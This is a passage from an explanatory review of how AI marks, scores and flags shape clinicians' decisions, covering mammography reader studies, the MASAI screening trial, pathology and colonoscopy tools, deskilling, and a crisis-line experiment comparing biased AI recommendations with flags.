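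When cancer was rare, a correct box roughly halved the miss rate, but the lack of an expected box multiplied it by two and a half. Weighting the last three rows by the number of cancers in each gives an overall miss rate of about 11.5%, slightly higher than with no boxes. The comparison is rough because the groups contained different people, and those with boxes viewed five times as many images in the rare-cancer condition. Still, it shows how a mark can work as intended without increasing the total number of cancers found.

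People missed more cancers when an image had no box than when the box was in the wrong place. They took about 0.75 seconds to clear a healthy image with a box and 0.67 seconds to clear one without. People who never saw boxes took 0.93 seconds, though they had fewer images to judge. This suggests that people missed cancers on unmarked images partly because they stopped searching too soon, while even a wrong box gave them a reason to keep looking.

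The pattern changed when Kunar and colleagues had people search for a range of cancerous and benign masses, which is closer to a radiologist's job. When targets were rare and there were no boxes, participants missed 20.0% of the cancers. In a later experiment with boxes, participants missed 3.0% of correctly marked cancers, 24.4% of those with a box elsewhere and 16.3% of those with no box. The absence of a box did not visibly increase missed cancers here, but there were many more false alarms, which in a screening programme would mean calling women back for unnecessary tests. Participants wrongly reported a mass on 13.1% of healthy images in the experiment without boxes, compared with 32.2% of unmarked healthy images and 47.0% of marked ones in the experiment with boxes.

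Kunar and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in which people searched for a letter T among Ls and missed unmarked targets more often than marked ones. That difference could arise just because marks help people find the marked targets. To show that a missing mark does harm, a researcher has to compare how often people miss an unmarked target with how often they miss it in the same image when no marks are in use.

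In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) compared professional mammogram readers who had the software's output with others who didn't. Twenty readers saw 60 cases with the output and decided which women to recall for further tests, while nineteen others judged the same cases without it. Thirty of the cases contained cancer, and the researchers had deliberately chosen these so that the software was wrong about half of them. The readers who had the software found a significantly smaller share of the cancers, and the gap was widest for cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly. Some of the gap may reflect differences in skill, because the two groups consisted of different people. The study also can't show whether the software would do harm overall in ordinary use, because the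 researchers chose so many cases that it got wrong.

A University of Nottingham study published in July 2026 avoided the first of these problems by having the same people read every case twice. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers judged the cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial system that outlined suspicious regions. The system gave each outlined region a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and showed only regions that scored at least 10. Readers saw the score as well as the outline, so the effects can't be credited to the outline alone. The final analysis covered 60 cases, and the AI was wrong on 28 of them.

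On the 14 cancers that the AI failed to detect, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or four or five more missed cancers. On 14 healthy cases with false marks, specificity rose from 21% to 39% with AI, so readers were less likely to recall these women. In one healthy case, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI. Only two still did when the AI outlined three regions, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. The low scores may have reassured the readers.

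Eye tracking showed that in cases with undetected cancers, readers made about 6% fewer fixations per second when they had AI, and each fixation was about 4% shorter. Both differences were statistically significant, but they look far too small to explain the loss of nearly half of the cancers that readers had found alone. It seems more likely that many readers saw the suspicious area and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it or had given all its marks low scores. If so, the AI mostly caused decision errors. Missing marks may not explain the whole drop, though. Readers recalled fewer women in both groups of cases, and the AI session always came second, so they may have become more cautious about recalling anyone.

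### What readers make of an unmarked area

A reader can reasonably assume that an unmarked image is probably normal. In the rare-cancer condition of the first experiment with boxes, one image in 50 contained a cancer, but only 20 of the 3,750 images without a box did, or about one in 190. Even a perfectly rational reader would search those images a little less carefully. But the cancers in them are the ones the software missed, so they will be found only if the reader still searches carefully. The boxes were weak evidence by comparison. Only 60 of the 1,250 images with a box had it around a cancer, so a reader who checked every box would find no cancer in about 95% of them.

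Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested whether it is better to tell readers outright that the software has found nothing. They used written messages next to the mammogram instead of marks on it. These messages give an answer, so the display isn't a highlighting design, but the experiments separate the effect of implying that nothing was found from the effect of saying so. Between 36 and 39 people without medical training took part in each of four experiments. Everyone judged 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer, and the software was right about two thirds of the time.

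In two of the experiments, a message appeared only when the software suspected cancer. In the other two, every image had a message, which was either "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Absent" in one experiment and "Cancer Likely" or "Cancer Not Likely" in the other. Participants missed more cancers when every image had a message, and the gap between flagged and unflagged cancers was wider. False alarms didn't differ detectably. Participants missed the fewest cancers when they saw "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the rest. A message that cancer is absent or unlikely therefore seems to do more harm than no message.

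These experiments also suggest that visual prominence isn't the only reason people rely on marks. A bright red box captures attention whether or not the reader wants it to, which could lead them to neglect the rest of the image. But people also relied on the text messages, which didn't cover or point to any part of the breast. The exception was that when "Cancer Likely" appeared only on suspicious images, people missed more of the flagged cancers than the unflagged ones, and Patterson and Kunar couldn't explain why.

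To reduce search errors, software could track clinicians' eyes and show them which parts of an image they haven't looked at, without needing any information about disease. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* found no benefit from showing people where they had looked as they searched, even though people are bad at remembering which areas they have already searched. One possible reason is that such feedback can prompt a person to look at a neglected area but can't ensure that they look carefully enough to recognise what is there. More selective systems, such as ones that point only to unsearched places where lesions are likely, might do better.

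### Marks shown at once, later or on request

In the studies described so far, the marks appeared together with the image. Software can also show them only after the reader has finished a first search, or only when the reader asks. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, compared these arrangements in two experiments, each with 20 people who had no medical training. In each arrangement, participants judged 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer. As in the earlier work, boxes surrounded the cancer on 60 of these, marked the wrong place on 20 and were absent from the other 20. The boxes had no scores.

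In the first experiment, participants either saw the boxes immediately or gave an answer first and then chose whether to check it against the software. They missed fewer cancers when the boxes appeared immediately (26% versus 32%) but raised more false alarms (30% versus 17%). The main reason is that participants who had the choice checked the software's output on only 34% of images. They checked about 40% of the images with cancer and 35% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance. A person who has overlooked a cancer usually doesn't know to check that image.

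In the second experiment, participants either saw the boxes immediately or always saw them after giving a first answer, which they could then change. Delaying the boxes reduced misses from 29% to 21%, with no detectable difference in false alarms. Kunar recommends the delay for all clinical use, and US radiologists already have to read a mammogram unaided before they turn the marks on.

When the box was correct, the delay led people to miss more cancers, 11% instead of 6%. They had already committed to an answer and sometimes stuck to it, like the radiologists who diagnosed prostate cancer before seeing the AI's reading. The overall improvement came from cancers where the box was in the wrong place. But participants only had to say whether a cancer was present, not where it was. Someone who first answered "no cancer", then saw a box around healthy tissue and switched to "cancer", would have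 been scored as correct. Participants spent about half a second on the second look, compared with 1.25 seconds on the first, so they probably didn't search the image again and find the real tumour. In a clinic, recalling such a patient for more tests might still lead to the right diagnosis, but a biopsy of the marked spot would miss the cancer.

Signal detection measures fit this interpretation. When the boxes came later, people were no better overall at telling images with cancer from those without (discriminability, d′), but they needed less evidence to say "cancer" (a lower criterion, c). A lower criterion would normally produce more false alarms too, and Kunar calls the combination of results puzzling. Delayed marks may still be the best choice, but the experiment supports them less strongly than the drop in misses suggests. The delay would also be less attractive if the AI marked nearly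 every cancer correctly, because correct boxes worked best when people saw them immediately.

Du-Crow and colleagues, whose work Kunar discusses, raise another objection to delayed marks. They argue that readers who know the marks are coming will rely on them and search less carefully the first time. Their eye-tracking data showed that people covered less of the image before the marks appeared than they did when they had no software. Kunar's participants still did better with delayed marks, but that experiment had no group without software.

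Hiding the marks until the reader asks for them has worked better with professional readers. *An interactive computer aided decision support system for detection of masses*, by Karssemeijer, Hupse and colleagues, describes a workstation on which a reader can query any part of a mammogram for the software's findings. They designed it to help with decisions rather than to prevent oversights. When a radiologist is unsure about a spot, they can query it, and a mark with a score appears if the software also found it suspicious. This avoids drawing attention to harmless spots, and the lack of a mark on an unqueried area gives the reader no information about it. But the design can't correct search errors, because readers don't query places they haven't noticed. It therefore suits mammography only if Karssemeijer is right that misinterpretation causes most misses.

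*Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography*, by Hupse, Samulski and colleagues, compared this design with ordinary marks that appear without a query. Readers detected malignant masses better with the interactive design, according to Medical Xpress' *Interactive decision support system ups breast CA detection* (2013). The score may have helped, since it gave readers the software's rating of how suspicious a spot was when they were unsure about it.

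Kunar suggests two reasons why Hupse and colleagues found a benefit and Kunar's own experiment didn't. Cancers were much more common in Hupse and colleagues' test set than in real screening, and Kunar's participants seldom asked to see the boxes. The difference in the participants' training probably matters too, because a radiologist knows which shadows are ambiguous and can ask about those, while a student who has only just learned to recognise tumours may not. However, even the radiologists made limited use of the queries, and they couldn't benefit from marks they never asked to see.

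### Boxes on pathology slides

A mark can also save effort, which matters most when the image is too large to search completely. Pathologists look for tumour cells in scanned slides of tissue that can contain billions of pixels, and they have to zoom in to see individual cells. Gu, Huang and colleagues built a system called Impetus to guide this search and watched eight pathologists use it on slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients (*Lessons Learned from Designing an AI-Enabled Diagnosis Tool for Pathologists*, 2021). The pathologists, who had between one and 43 years of experience, each diagnosed 12 slides with Impetus and four with a basic viewer.

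When a pathologist opens a slide, Impetus divides it into small patches and finds those that look most unlike the rest. It groups neighbouring outliers into clusters and draws yellow boxes around the two largest. An optional "attention map" colours the whole slide by how unusual each patch is. The software learns from regions the pathologist labels as tumour or normal and updates its marks. Impetus also fills in a diagnosis on slides where it is fairly confident, so only the boxes and the attention map count as highlighting.

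The pathologists used the boxes more than any other feature. They began almost every slide by zooming in on the boxes, which one said took less effort than the usual way of reading a slide. The attention map added little. "The box is enough to direct my attention," one pathologist said. The map showed the same information in more detail, but the pathologists had to pan across it and interpret its colours.

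The pathologists were less happy with the choice of regions. The researchers had explained that the boxes marked visual outliers, and everyone said they understood, but they still didn't know from this why a particular patch of tissue was worth a look. One found the choice "a little bit random", and another noticed that the software kept picking out fat. Gu and colleagues propose letting pathologists click on a box to compare its contents with ordinary tissue from the same slide. They would show this only on request, because an explanation next to every box would use up the time the boxes save.

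The pathologists also didn't know how to interpret the unmarked parts of the slide. "Am I supposed to assume the rest of it is normal?" one asked. They couldn't assume so, because the software always drew boxes around the two largest clusters and was poor at detecting small tumours. Pathologists most wanted help with small tumours, since they could find large ones quickly by themselves. When Impetus reported with high confidence that a slide contained no tumour, they tended to examine it anyway, because a single tumour makes a slide positive and they have to check all of it before calling it negative.

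Gu and colleagues saw no sign that the pathologists deferred to the software, but this is weak evidence because the researchers were collecting reactions and didn't compare diagnostic accuracy with and without the boxes. The system was obviously imperfect, and the pathologists' distrust of it may have kept them from deferring. They might be less cautious with a better one. Gu and colleagues suggest offering new boxes as the pathologist finishes with the old ones, so that the search continues. They would also show the five most suspicious regions on slides that the software classifies as negative. This could help the pathologist find a tumour that the software had scored too low, but it would also mean checking five harmless spots on most healthy slides.

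## Have systems that mark suspicious regions improved care in practice?

Experiments with a few dozen readers can show how marks change decisions, but not whether patients end up better off. Breast screening has the longest record outside the laboratory. The FDA approved the first software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998, and in 2002 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began to pay more for its use. By 2008, radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). Using the software cost more than $400 million a year.

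These early aids came close to pure highlighting. The software only marked areas. The radiologist first read the images unaided, then decided whether any of the marked areas justified a recall.

### False marks when cancer is rare

Lehman and colleagues consider an optimistic case in which the software's marks help radiologists find 20% more cancers. Radiologists reading alone find four or five cancers per 1,000 women screened, so they would find about one more. But the software would also put between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks on those women's mammograms, and the radiologist would have to act on the one useful mark and dismiss the rest.

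If the software makes 2,000 false marks per 1,000 women and the radiologist correctly dismisses 99% of them, the remaining 20 could still send 20 healthy women for further tests. American radiologists recalled about 86 healthy women per 1,000 without the software, so false recalls would rise by nearly a quarter to find one more cancer.

The ratio is so poor mainly because cancer is rare. If half the mammograms in a test set showed cancer, 1,000 mammograms would contain 500 cancers instead of about five, and the same software would help find one extra cancer for every 20 to 40 false marks. The early studies in its favour used selected mammograms and measured how many cancers the software marked, which is weak evidence of how a radiologist copes with thousands of false marks.

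### Early aids in routine screening

Seven American screening centres that installed the software between 1998 and 2002 got roughly the results this arithmetic predicts. Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms. The number of cancers found barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women screened with the software had cancer, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

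The kind of cancer detected may have changed too. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues note in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that detection of in situ cancers rose by 34% after the software came into use, with no matching rise in invasive cancers. The 34% rise wasn't statistically significant either. In situ cancers are abnormal cells that have not spread into the surrounding tissue, and some would never have harmed the woman.

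Lehman and colleagues used far more data, comparing 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists read with the software between 2003 and 2009 to 129,807 read without it. They used cancer registries to identify women diagnosed with cancer within a year.

| | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
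| Sensitivity, 107 radiologists who read both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software didn't change the overall conclusion, so inexperience doesn't explain the lack of benefit. Radiologists using the software again found more in situ cancers, 1.2 per 1,000 mammograms compared with 0.9 without it.

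The last row is the most worrying because it compares the same radiologists with and without the software. Lehman and colleagues suspect that radiologists overlooked cancers that the software had failed to mark, as readers did in several of the laboratory experiments. But the evidence is weaker than the study's size suggests, because these 107 radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without the software, which would include about 225 cancers at the study's average rate. They may also have used the software more often for women whose mammograms were hard to read. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result.

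Specificity fell at the seven early centres but not in the later data, possibly because radiologists had by then learned to ignore most of the marks. Lehman and colleagues cite a large reader study of digital mammograms in which the marks had no overall influence on radiologists. Marks that radiologists ignore cause few false alarms but also help find few cancers. Whatever the reason, it is hard to identify any benefit to American women from the $400 million spent.

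### The MASAI trial

Newer detection software uses deep learning, in which large neural networks learn from examples. The best evidence on it comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support.

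The AI was a commercial system called Transpara. Its developers had trained it on more than 200,000 examinations in which they had labelled cancers, including some that radiologists had missed even though they were visible on earlier mammograms. Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations received each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

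For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious findings and scored each one from 1 to 98. Radiologists knew the overall score from the start but turned on the marks only at the end of their reading. The software labelled the top 1% of examinations "extra high risk", and radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Lång and colleagues reported how this worked for the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group.

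| Risk score | Women | Radiologists | Marks available | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | No | 6 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | Yes | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | Yes | 208 |

The radiologists found cancer in one in 14 women with a score of 10, but in only about one in 5,000 with a score of 7 or less. The 490 women in the extra-high-risk group had more than half of all the cancers found. The table probably slightly overstates the software's accuracy, because it leaves out cancers that the radiologists missed, and they may have searched low-scoring examinations less carefully. Even so, the radiologists worked under very different conditions from those who used the early aids. More than three quarters of examinations had no marks, and a radiologist who saw marks on a high-scoring examination had good reason to take them seriously.

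*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) added the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers found after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

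| | AI support | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In Lund University's trial, radiologists found 29% more cancers in the AI group than in the control group, with 44% fewer readings and practically the same number of false alarms. The early aids never achieved results nearly this good in practice. The reduced workload alone would matter in countries that are short of breast radiologists. The university says many Swedish regions have already started to use AI in screening.

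The university's announcement, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, also reports 12% fewer interval cancers, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. That is enough to show that AI support is not much worse than standard screening on this measure, which is what the trial was designed to test, but not enough to show that it is better.

The higher sensitivity is also hard to interpret. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, but doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group (338 at screening and 82 later) and 355 in the other. If the AI had only helped radiologists find cancers that would otherwise have surfaced within two years, the 76 extra cancers found at screening would have meant about 76 fewer interval cancers, but there were only 11 fewer. Chance may explain part of the gap, but most of the extra cancers would probably have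 stayed hidden for longer than two years. Finding such a cancer early may save a life or may lead to treatment for something that would never have caused trouble, and it raises the sensitivity figure either way.

The types of cancer found give some support to each view. The AI group had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with six in the other group, and no increase in low-grade in situ cancers. But grade I cancers, the least abnormal-looking invasive kind, accounted for 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* interprets the mostly small, invasive tumours as a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That may be right, but fewer advanced cancers in the next screening rounds would be much stronger evidence.

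The Swedish results may not carry over to the United States. Swedish radiologists in the trial recalled about 2% of women, while the American radiologists whom Lehman and colleagues studied recalled about 9%. In signal detection terms, the Americans had a lower criterion, meaning they recalled women on weaker evidence. A radiologist who already recalls most women with a doubtful shadow leaves fewer cancers for the AI to point out.

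### Marks, scores and the number of readers

The MASAI trial can't show how much the marks contributed. Radiologists in the AI group knew each woman's risk score, saw marks on some examinations, usually worked without a second reader, and had instructions to recall women in the top 1%. None of these conditions applied in the control group, so the trial measured only their combined effect.

The change in the number of readers probably didn't cause the gain. Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that a second reader finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, so removing that reader for 92% of women should, if anything, have lowered detection. A Spanish study that Hernström and colleagues describe kept two readers for everyone and gave them AI support. Among women who had standard mammograms, the detection rate was 8.1 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.7 in a matched group from before the AI.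 The recall rate was 6.6%, compared with 6.2%. The comparison wasn't randomised, but it suggests that information from an AI can raise detection without a change in the number of readers.

The effect of the scores is harder to separate from that of the marks. In the first part of MASAI, 238 of the 244 cancers found were in women with scores of 8 or more, for whom radiologists could also see marks. The researchers also wanted the scores to influence decisions. They expected radiologists to become stricter about recalling low-risk women and more willing to recall high-risk ones, which Hernström and colleagues call a "beneficial bias". This could increase the number of cancers found even if the software never marked anything, because radiologists have good reason to look again at a doubtful shadow when they know that the examination belongs to a group in which one woman in 14 has cancer.

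A score can also be useful when the mark is wrong. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed 46 interval cancers from screening with tomosynthesis, a kind of three-dimensional mammogram. The AI had marked the true site of the cancer in 16 cases and the wrong site in 11. It had still correctly scored those 11 examinations as suspicious, at 8 or above. A radiologist who responded to the score by searching the whole breast, instead of checking only the marked site, might have found the tumour.

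Some screening programmes could use the AI's score without showing radiologists any marks at first. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's score was above a set level, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than ordinary double reading. An AI can therefore be useful without showing marks during the first reading, although marks may still help.

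Hernström and colleagues suggest that MASAI succeeded partly because radiologists saw the scores and marks as they read. Two earlier studies, from Sweden and Hungary, found only 4–5% more cancers with AI and a single reader than with two unaided readers. But those studies used different software, so they are only roughly comparable to MASAI.

The older randomised evidence has the same limitation. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) describes a trial with 31,057 women that compared one reader using the software's marks with two readers. It tested whether the software could replace the second reader, not whether marks help a given reader.

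In MASAI, each radiologist first read the mammogram with only the score and then turned on the marks. If the researchers had recorded a decision at both points, the changes between them would have shown what the marks added. A trial could also test this by randomly hiding the marks on some women's mammograms while showing the scores for all of them.

Better software won't necessarily make the marks more useful for finding cancers that radiologists miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings.

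### What the mammography record says about verdicts

Radiologists using the early aids saw marks without a verdict, and the aids brought no clear benefit. In MASAI, radiologists received marks together with scores and, for the top 1%, an instruction to recall, and they found many more cancers. The verdict may have made the difference, but the software had also become much more accurate by then, and the two settings differed in recall rates and the number of readers. Marks alone from an accurate system might have worked just as well in Sweden.

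The instruction to recall is the closest thing to a recommendation in the trial, and radiologists followed it for only 38.9% of the women in the extra-high-risk group. In the first part of the trial, radiologists recalled 189 of the 490 women in this group, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. If they had always followed the instruction, they would have recalled another 301 women, increasing the AI group's total recalls by about a third.

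These decisions show that experienced radiologists can overrule many strong flags and still find more cancers than when they read in pairs without AI. Testing whether they would have judged better without the flags would take a trial in which every radiologist uses the same software but only some see its flags. Neither the early studies nor MASAI used this design.

A much larger trial is now under way in England. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). A trial that large could detect a fairly small change in interval cancers, which MASAI could not. Researchers will learn more about highlighting from it if some of the radiologists see only the marks.

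### Live boxes in colonoscopy

According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the evidence that AI helps doctors with perceptual tasks is strongest in breast screening and colonoscopy, where it has been tested in randomised trials. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel to look for polyps, growths on its lining. Detection software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor then decides whether it is one and whether to remove it.

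During a colonoscopy, the doctor can't finish an unaided reading before turning on the software's boxes, as a mammogram reader can, because the camera has moved on by then. A false box may take only a few seconds to check, whereas a false mark on a mammogram can lead to another appointment. The software can mark only what the camera shows, so if a fold of the bowel hides a polyp, the doctor still has to steer the camera to it.

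The usual measure of success is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a kind of polyp that can turn into cancer. Researchers can also examine the same patient twice in a row and count the growths that the first examination missed. These measures show whether the boxes help doctors find more growths, but they don't directly show whether fewer people get cancer, because a tiny adenoma counts as much as a large, advanced one that is far more likely to become dangerous. If the boxes mostly revealed tiny growths, patients would have more polyps removed and more follow-up examinations, perhaps with little added protection. The extra breast cancers found in MASAI raise a similar problem.

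### Losing the ability to work without marks

Doctors who get used to marks may become worse at finding disease without them. That would matter whenever the software failed or was unavailable, and it would make doctors less able to catch its mistakes. If doctors find less disease in unaided examinations after their hospital introduces AI than they did before, they may have lost skill. But the examinations they still do without AI may involve different patients or busier days, which could explain the fall instead.

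MASAI offers some indirect evidence on whether working with AI quickly damages radiologists' unaided reading, because the same 16 radiologists read for both groups. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide whether to read with AI or without it. If working with AI had quickly made their unaided reading worse, they should have found fewer cancers than usual in the control group. They found 5.0 per 1,000 women, about the same as the screening programme had found before the trial.

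The later months are slightly less reassuring. Subtracting Lång and colleagues' figures from the final ones gives about 4.6 cancers per 1,000 for the last quarter of the control group, down from 5.1 in the earlier part. In the AI group, the rate rose from 6.1 to 7.2. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to use the AI and coming to trust it more. The gap would also widen if the radiologists had become worse at reading without AI, but the control figure for those months is based on only 59 cancers, and a drop of that size could easily be chance.

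The American data don't suggest a loss of skill either. The 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the early software typically used it for 93% of them, yet their sensitivity without it was 89.6%, at least as high as the average for all unaided readings. They may have learned to disregard the marks and so never come to depend on them. The Swedish radiologists had better software but still read without it about half the time, which probably helped keep them in practice. Neither study shows what would happen to the skill of a radiologist who used accurate marks on every mammogram for years.

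## What happens when AI flags patient information instead of recommending an action?

A box on a mammogram shows a radiologist where to check. When software highlights facts about a patient, they are often harder to check. A warning that someone may become violent doesn't point to anything a doctor can see, and a physician who reads ten highlighted test results can't tell from them whether an eleventh mattered. The evidence is also more limited than for mammography, and the main studies use past or invented cases instead of patients under treatment.

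### One signal, two wordings

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) compares flags with recommendations unusually directly. The researchers recruited 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada, and 516 non-experts through social media and university mailing lists. Every participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. For the same emergency, the researchers randomly varied whether the summary described the man as Caucasian or African-American and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

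One group had no AI. The other four saw output from either a biased or an unbiased version of GPT-2, an older language model. The biased version was much more likely to suggest the police if the man was African-American or Muslim. Training it on just 2,000 short example sentences produced this bias. Some participants saw a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a flag that read "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence".

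The table gives odds ratios for calling the police. Odds are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 1 means the odds are the same in both situations. If clinicians called the police for 30% of Caucasian men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean they called for about 40% of African-American men in the same circumstances. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

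| | No AI | Biased recommendation | Biased flag | Unbiased recommendation | Unbiased flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: African-American vs Caucasian | 0.84 | 1.54* | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| Clinicians: Muslim vs religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49* | 0.79 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Non-experts: African-American vs Caucasian | 1.10 | 1.55* | 1.02 | 0.89 | 1.14 |
| Non-experts: Muslim vs religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72* | 0.83 | 1.07 | 0.78 |
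| Clinicians: AI suggested police vs it did not | – | 2.82* | 0.87 | 2.74* | 1.57* |
| Non-experts: AI suggested police vs it did not | – | 3.82* | 0.99 | 2.87* | 1.18 |

Without AI, neither clinicians nor non-experts called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When a biased model recommended what to do, both groups did so, and the clinicians' training did not appear to protect them from the bias. When the same model only flagged a risk of violence, the disparities were no longer detectable.

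This is striking because the software flagged exactly the cases where it would otherwise have recommended calling the police. Given the instructions, a perfectly logical reader would have responded to the flag and the recommendation the same way.

Adam and colleagues analysed each group separately, but their confidence intervals allow a rough comparison between groups. The gap between recommendations and flags looks too large to be chance for religion, but it is less certain for race and could easily be chance among clinicians. The clearest difference is in how closely people followed the biased model. Its recommendations nearly tripled the odds that a clinician would call the police, while its flags had no detectable effect.

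### The price of a weaker influence

If the biased flags had no detectable effect on anyone, they may have been harmless only because people ignored them, as American radiologists may have learned to ignore the early computer-generated marks on mammograms.

Adam and colleagues read the result more favourably, arguing that the flags left people enough room to use their own judgement and correct for the model's mistakes. The clinicians' results fit this reading, since clinicians followed the unbiased flags to some extent (an odds ratio of 1.57) and the biased ones not at all. The researchers suggest that the biased model called for the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. That may be right, but the difference between clinicians' responses to the two kinds of flag is only borderline significant by the same rough comparison, and non-experts showed no clear response to either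 kind.

If the model is good, a flag's weaker influence is a disadvantage. Suppose a clinician would call the police in 30% of cases when an unbiased model didn't suggest it. By the odds ratios in the table, a recommendation would raise that to about 54% and a flag to about 40%. If the man really is dangerous, the missing calls could put first responders at risk. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) raises the same worry that tools that direct doctors' attention without telling them what to do are easier to ignore, which may reduce their benefit. The crisis-line experiment can't show how large the loss would be, because its main results measure disparities and agreement with the AI, not how often people decided correctly.

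The wording may not explain the whole effect. Participants in the recommendation groups saw advice on every call, including advice to send medical help, whereas those in the flag groups saw nothing when the model detected no risk. An explicit suggestion to send medical help probably pushes people away from the police more than a missing flag does. Similarly, Patterson and Kunar found that people missed more cancers on mammograms when the software also labelled the images it considered clear. Testing a third display, which adds a notice such as "no risk of violence detected" to unflagged calls, would separate the two explanations. Recommendations may also change how much evidence people require before they act. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found that recommendations lowered this threshold even when overall performance stayed the same.

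Participants were also reading short texts online, with no caller waiting. The texts stated the man's race and conveyed his religion through remarks, for example that he didn't drink because he was a practising Muslim. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that a name, a voice or a photograph might have triggered prejudices that the text did not, so they can't rule out that participants were already biased. A flag might also influence decisions more in a real call centre, where a worker who ignored one could have to explain why.

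### Adding a recommendation in trauma care

Mastrianni and colleagues later ran a different experiment on the same choice. Thirty-five surgeons, physicians and other clinicians from six American health systems each watched 12 simulated cases of injured children and decided whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They could answer during a spoken report, which lasted about 90 seconds, or in the 30 seconds after it. In three cases they had no AI, in three they saw the team's highlighting display, and in six they saw the same display followed by a risk estimate and a recommendation. The researchers deliberately made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

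The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with the information and recommendation as with no AI, a statistically significant difference. With the information alone, they were 1.26 times as high, which was not statistically significant. These results don't show that highlighting alone is worse than adding a recommendation, because the two AI displays didn't differ detectably from each other (odds ratio 1.44, confidence interval 0.96 to 2.14).

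The recommendation may not explain all of the gain. It appeared only after the spoken report ended, and in about a third of decisions the clinician had already answered and moved on. Clinicians switched from a wrong answer to a right one after seeing a correct recommendation only 15 times. Answers they settled on before the report ended were right 64% of the time in the recommendation cases and 55% of the time with information alone, even though the two displays were identical up to that point. The switches explain a little of that gap, because they removed some wrong answers from the early group, but chance or differences between the cases probably explain more.

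The highlighting display also added little information. It organised facts the clinicians were hearing anyway, whereas the flag in the crisis-line experiment conveyed a judgement by the model. Participants said they used the display to review findings and check their logic. They had fewer concerns about it than about the recommendations, but one surgical resident worried that it could put "emphasis on the wrong piece of information".

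### Highlighting what a physician will need from a record

Deciding which facts to emphasise is hard in intensive care, where one Canadian hospital recorded a median of 1,348 data points per patient per day. Designers can write rules, such as highlighting every abnormal result, but covering patients with several illnesses takes a great many rules. Andrew King, Shyam Visweswaran and others at the University of Pittsburgh have instead developed software that records which items physicians consider relevant in past cases and uses those records to predict which ones a physician will want in a new case.

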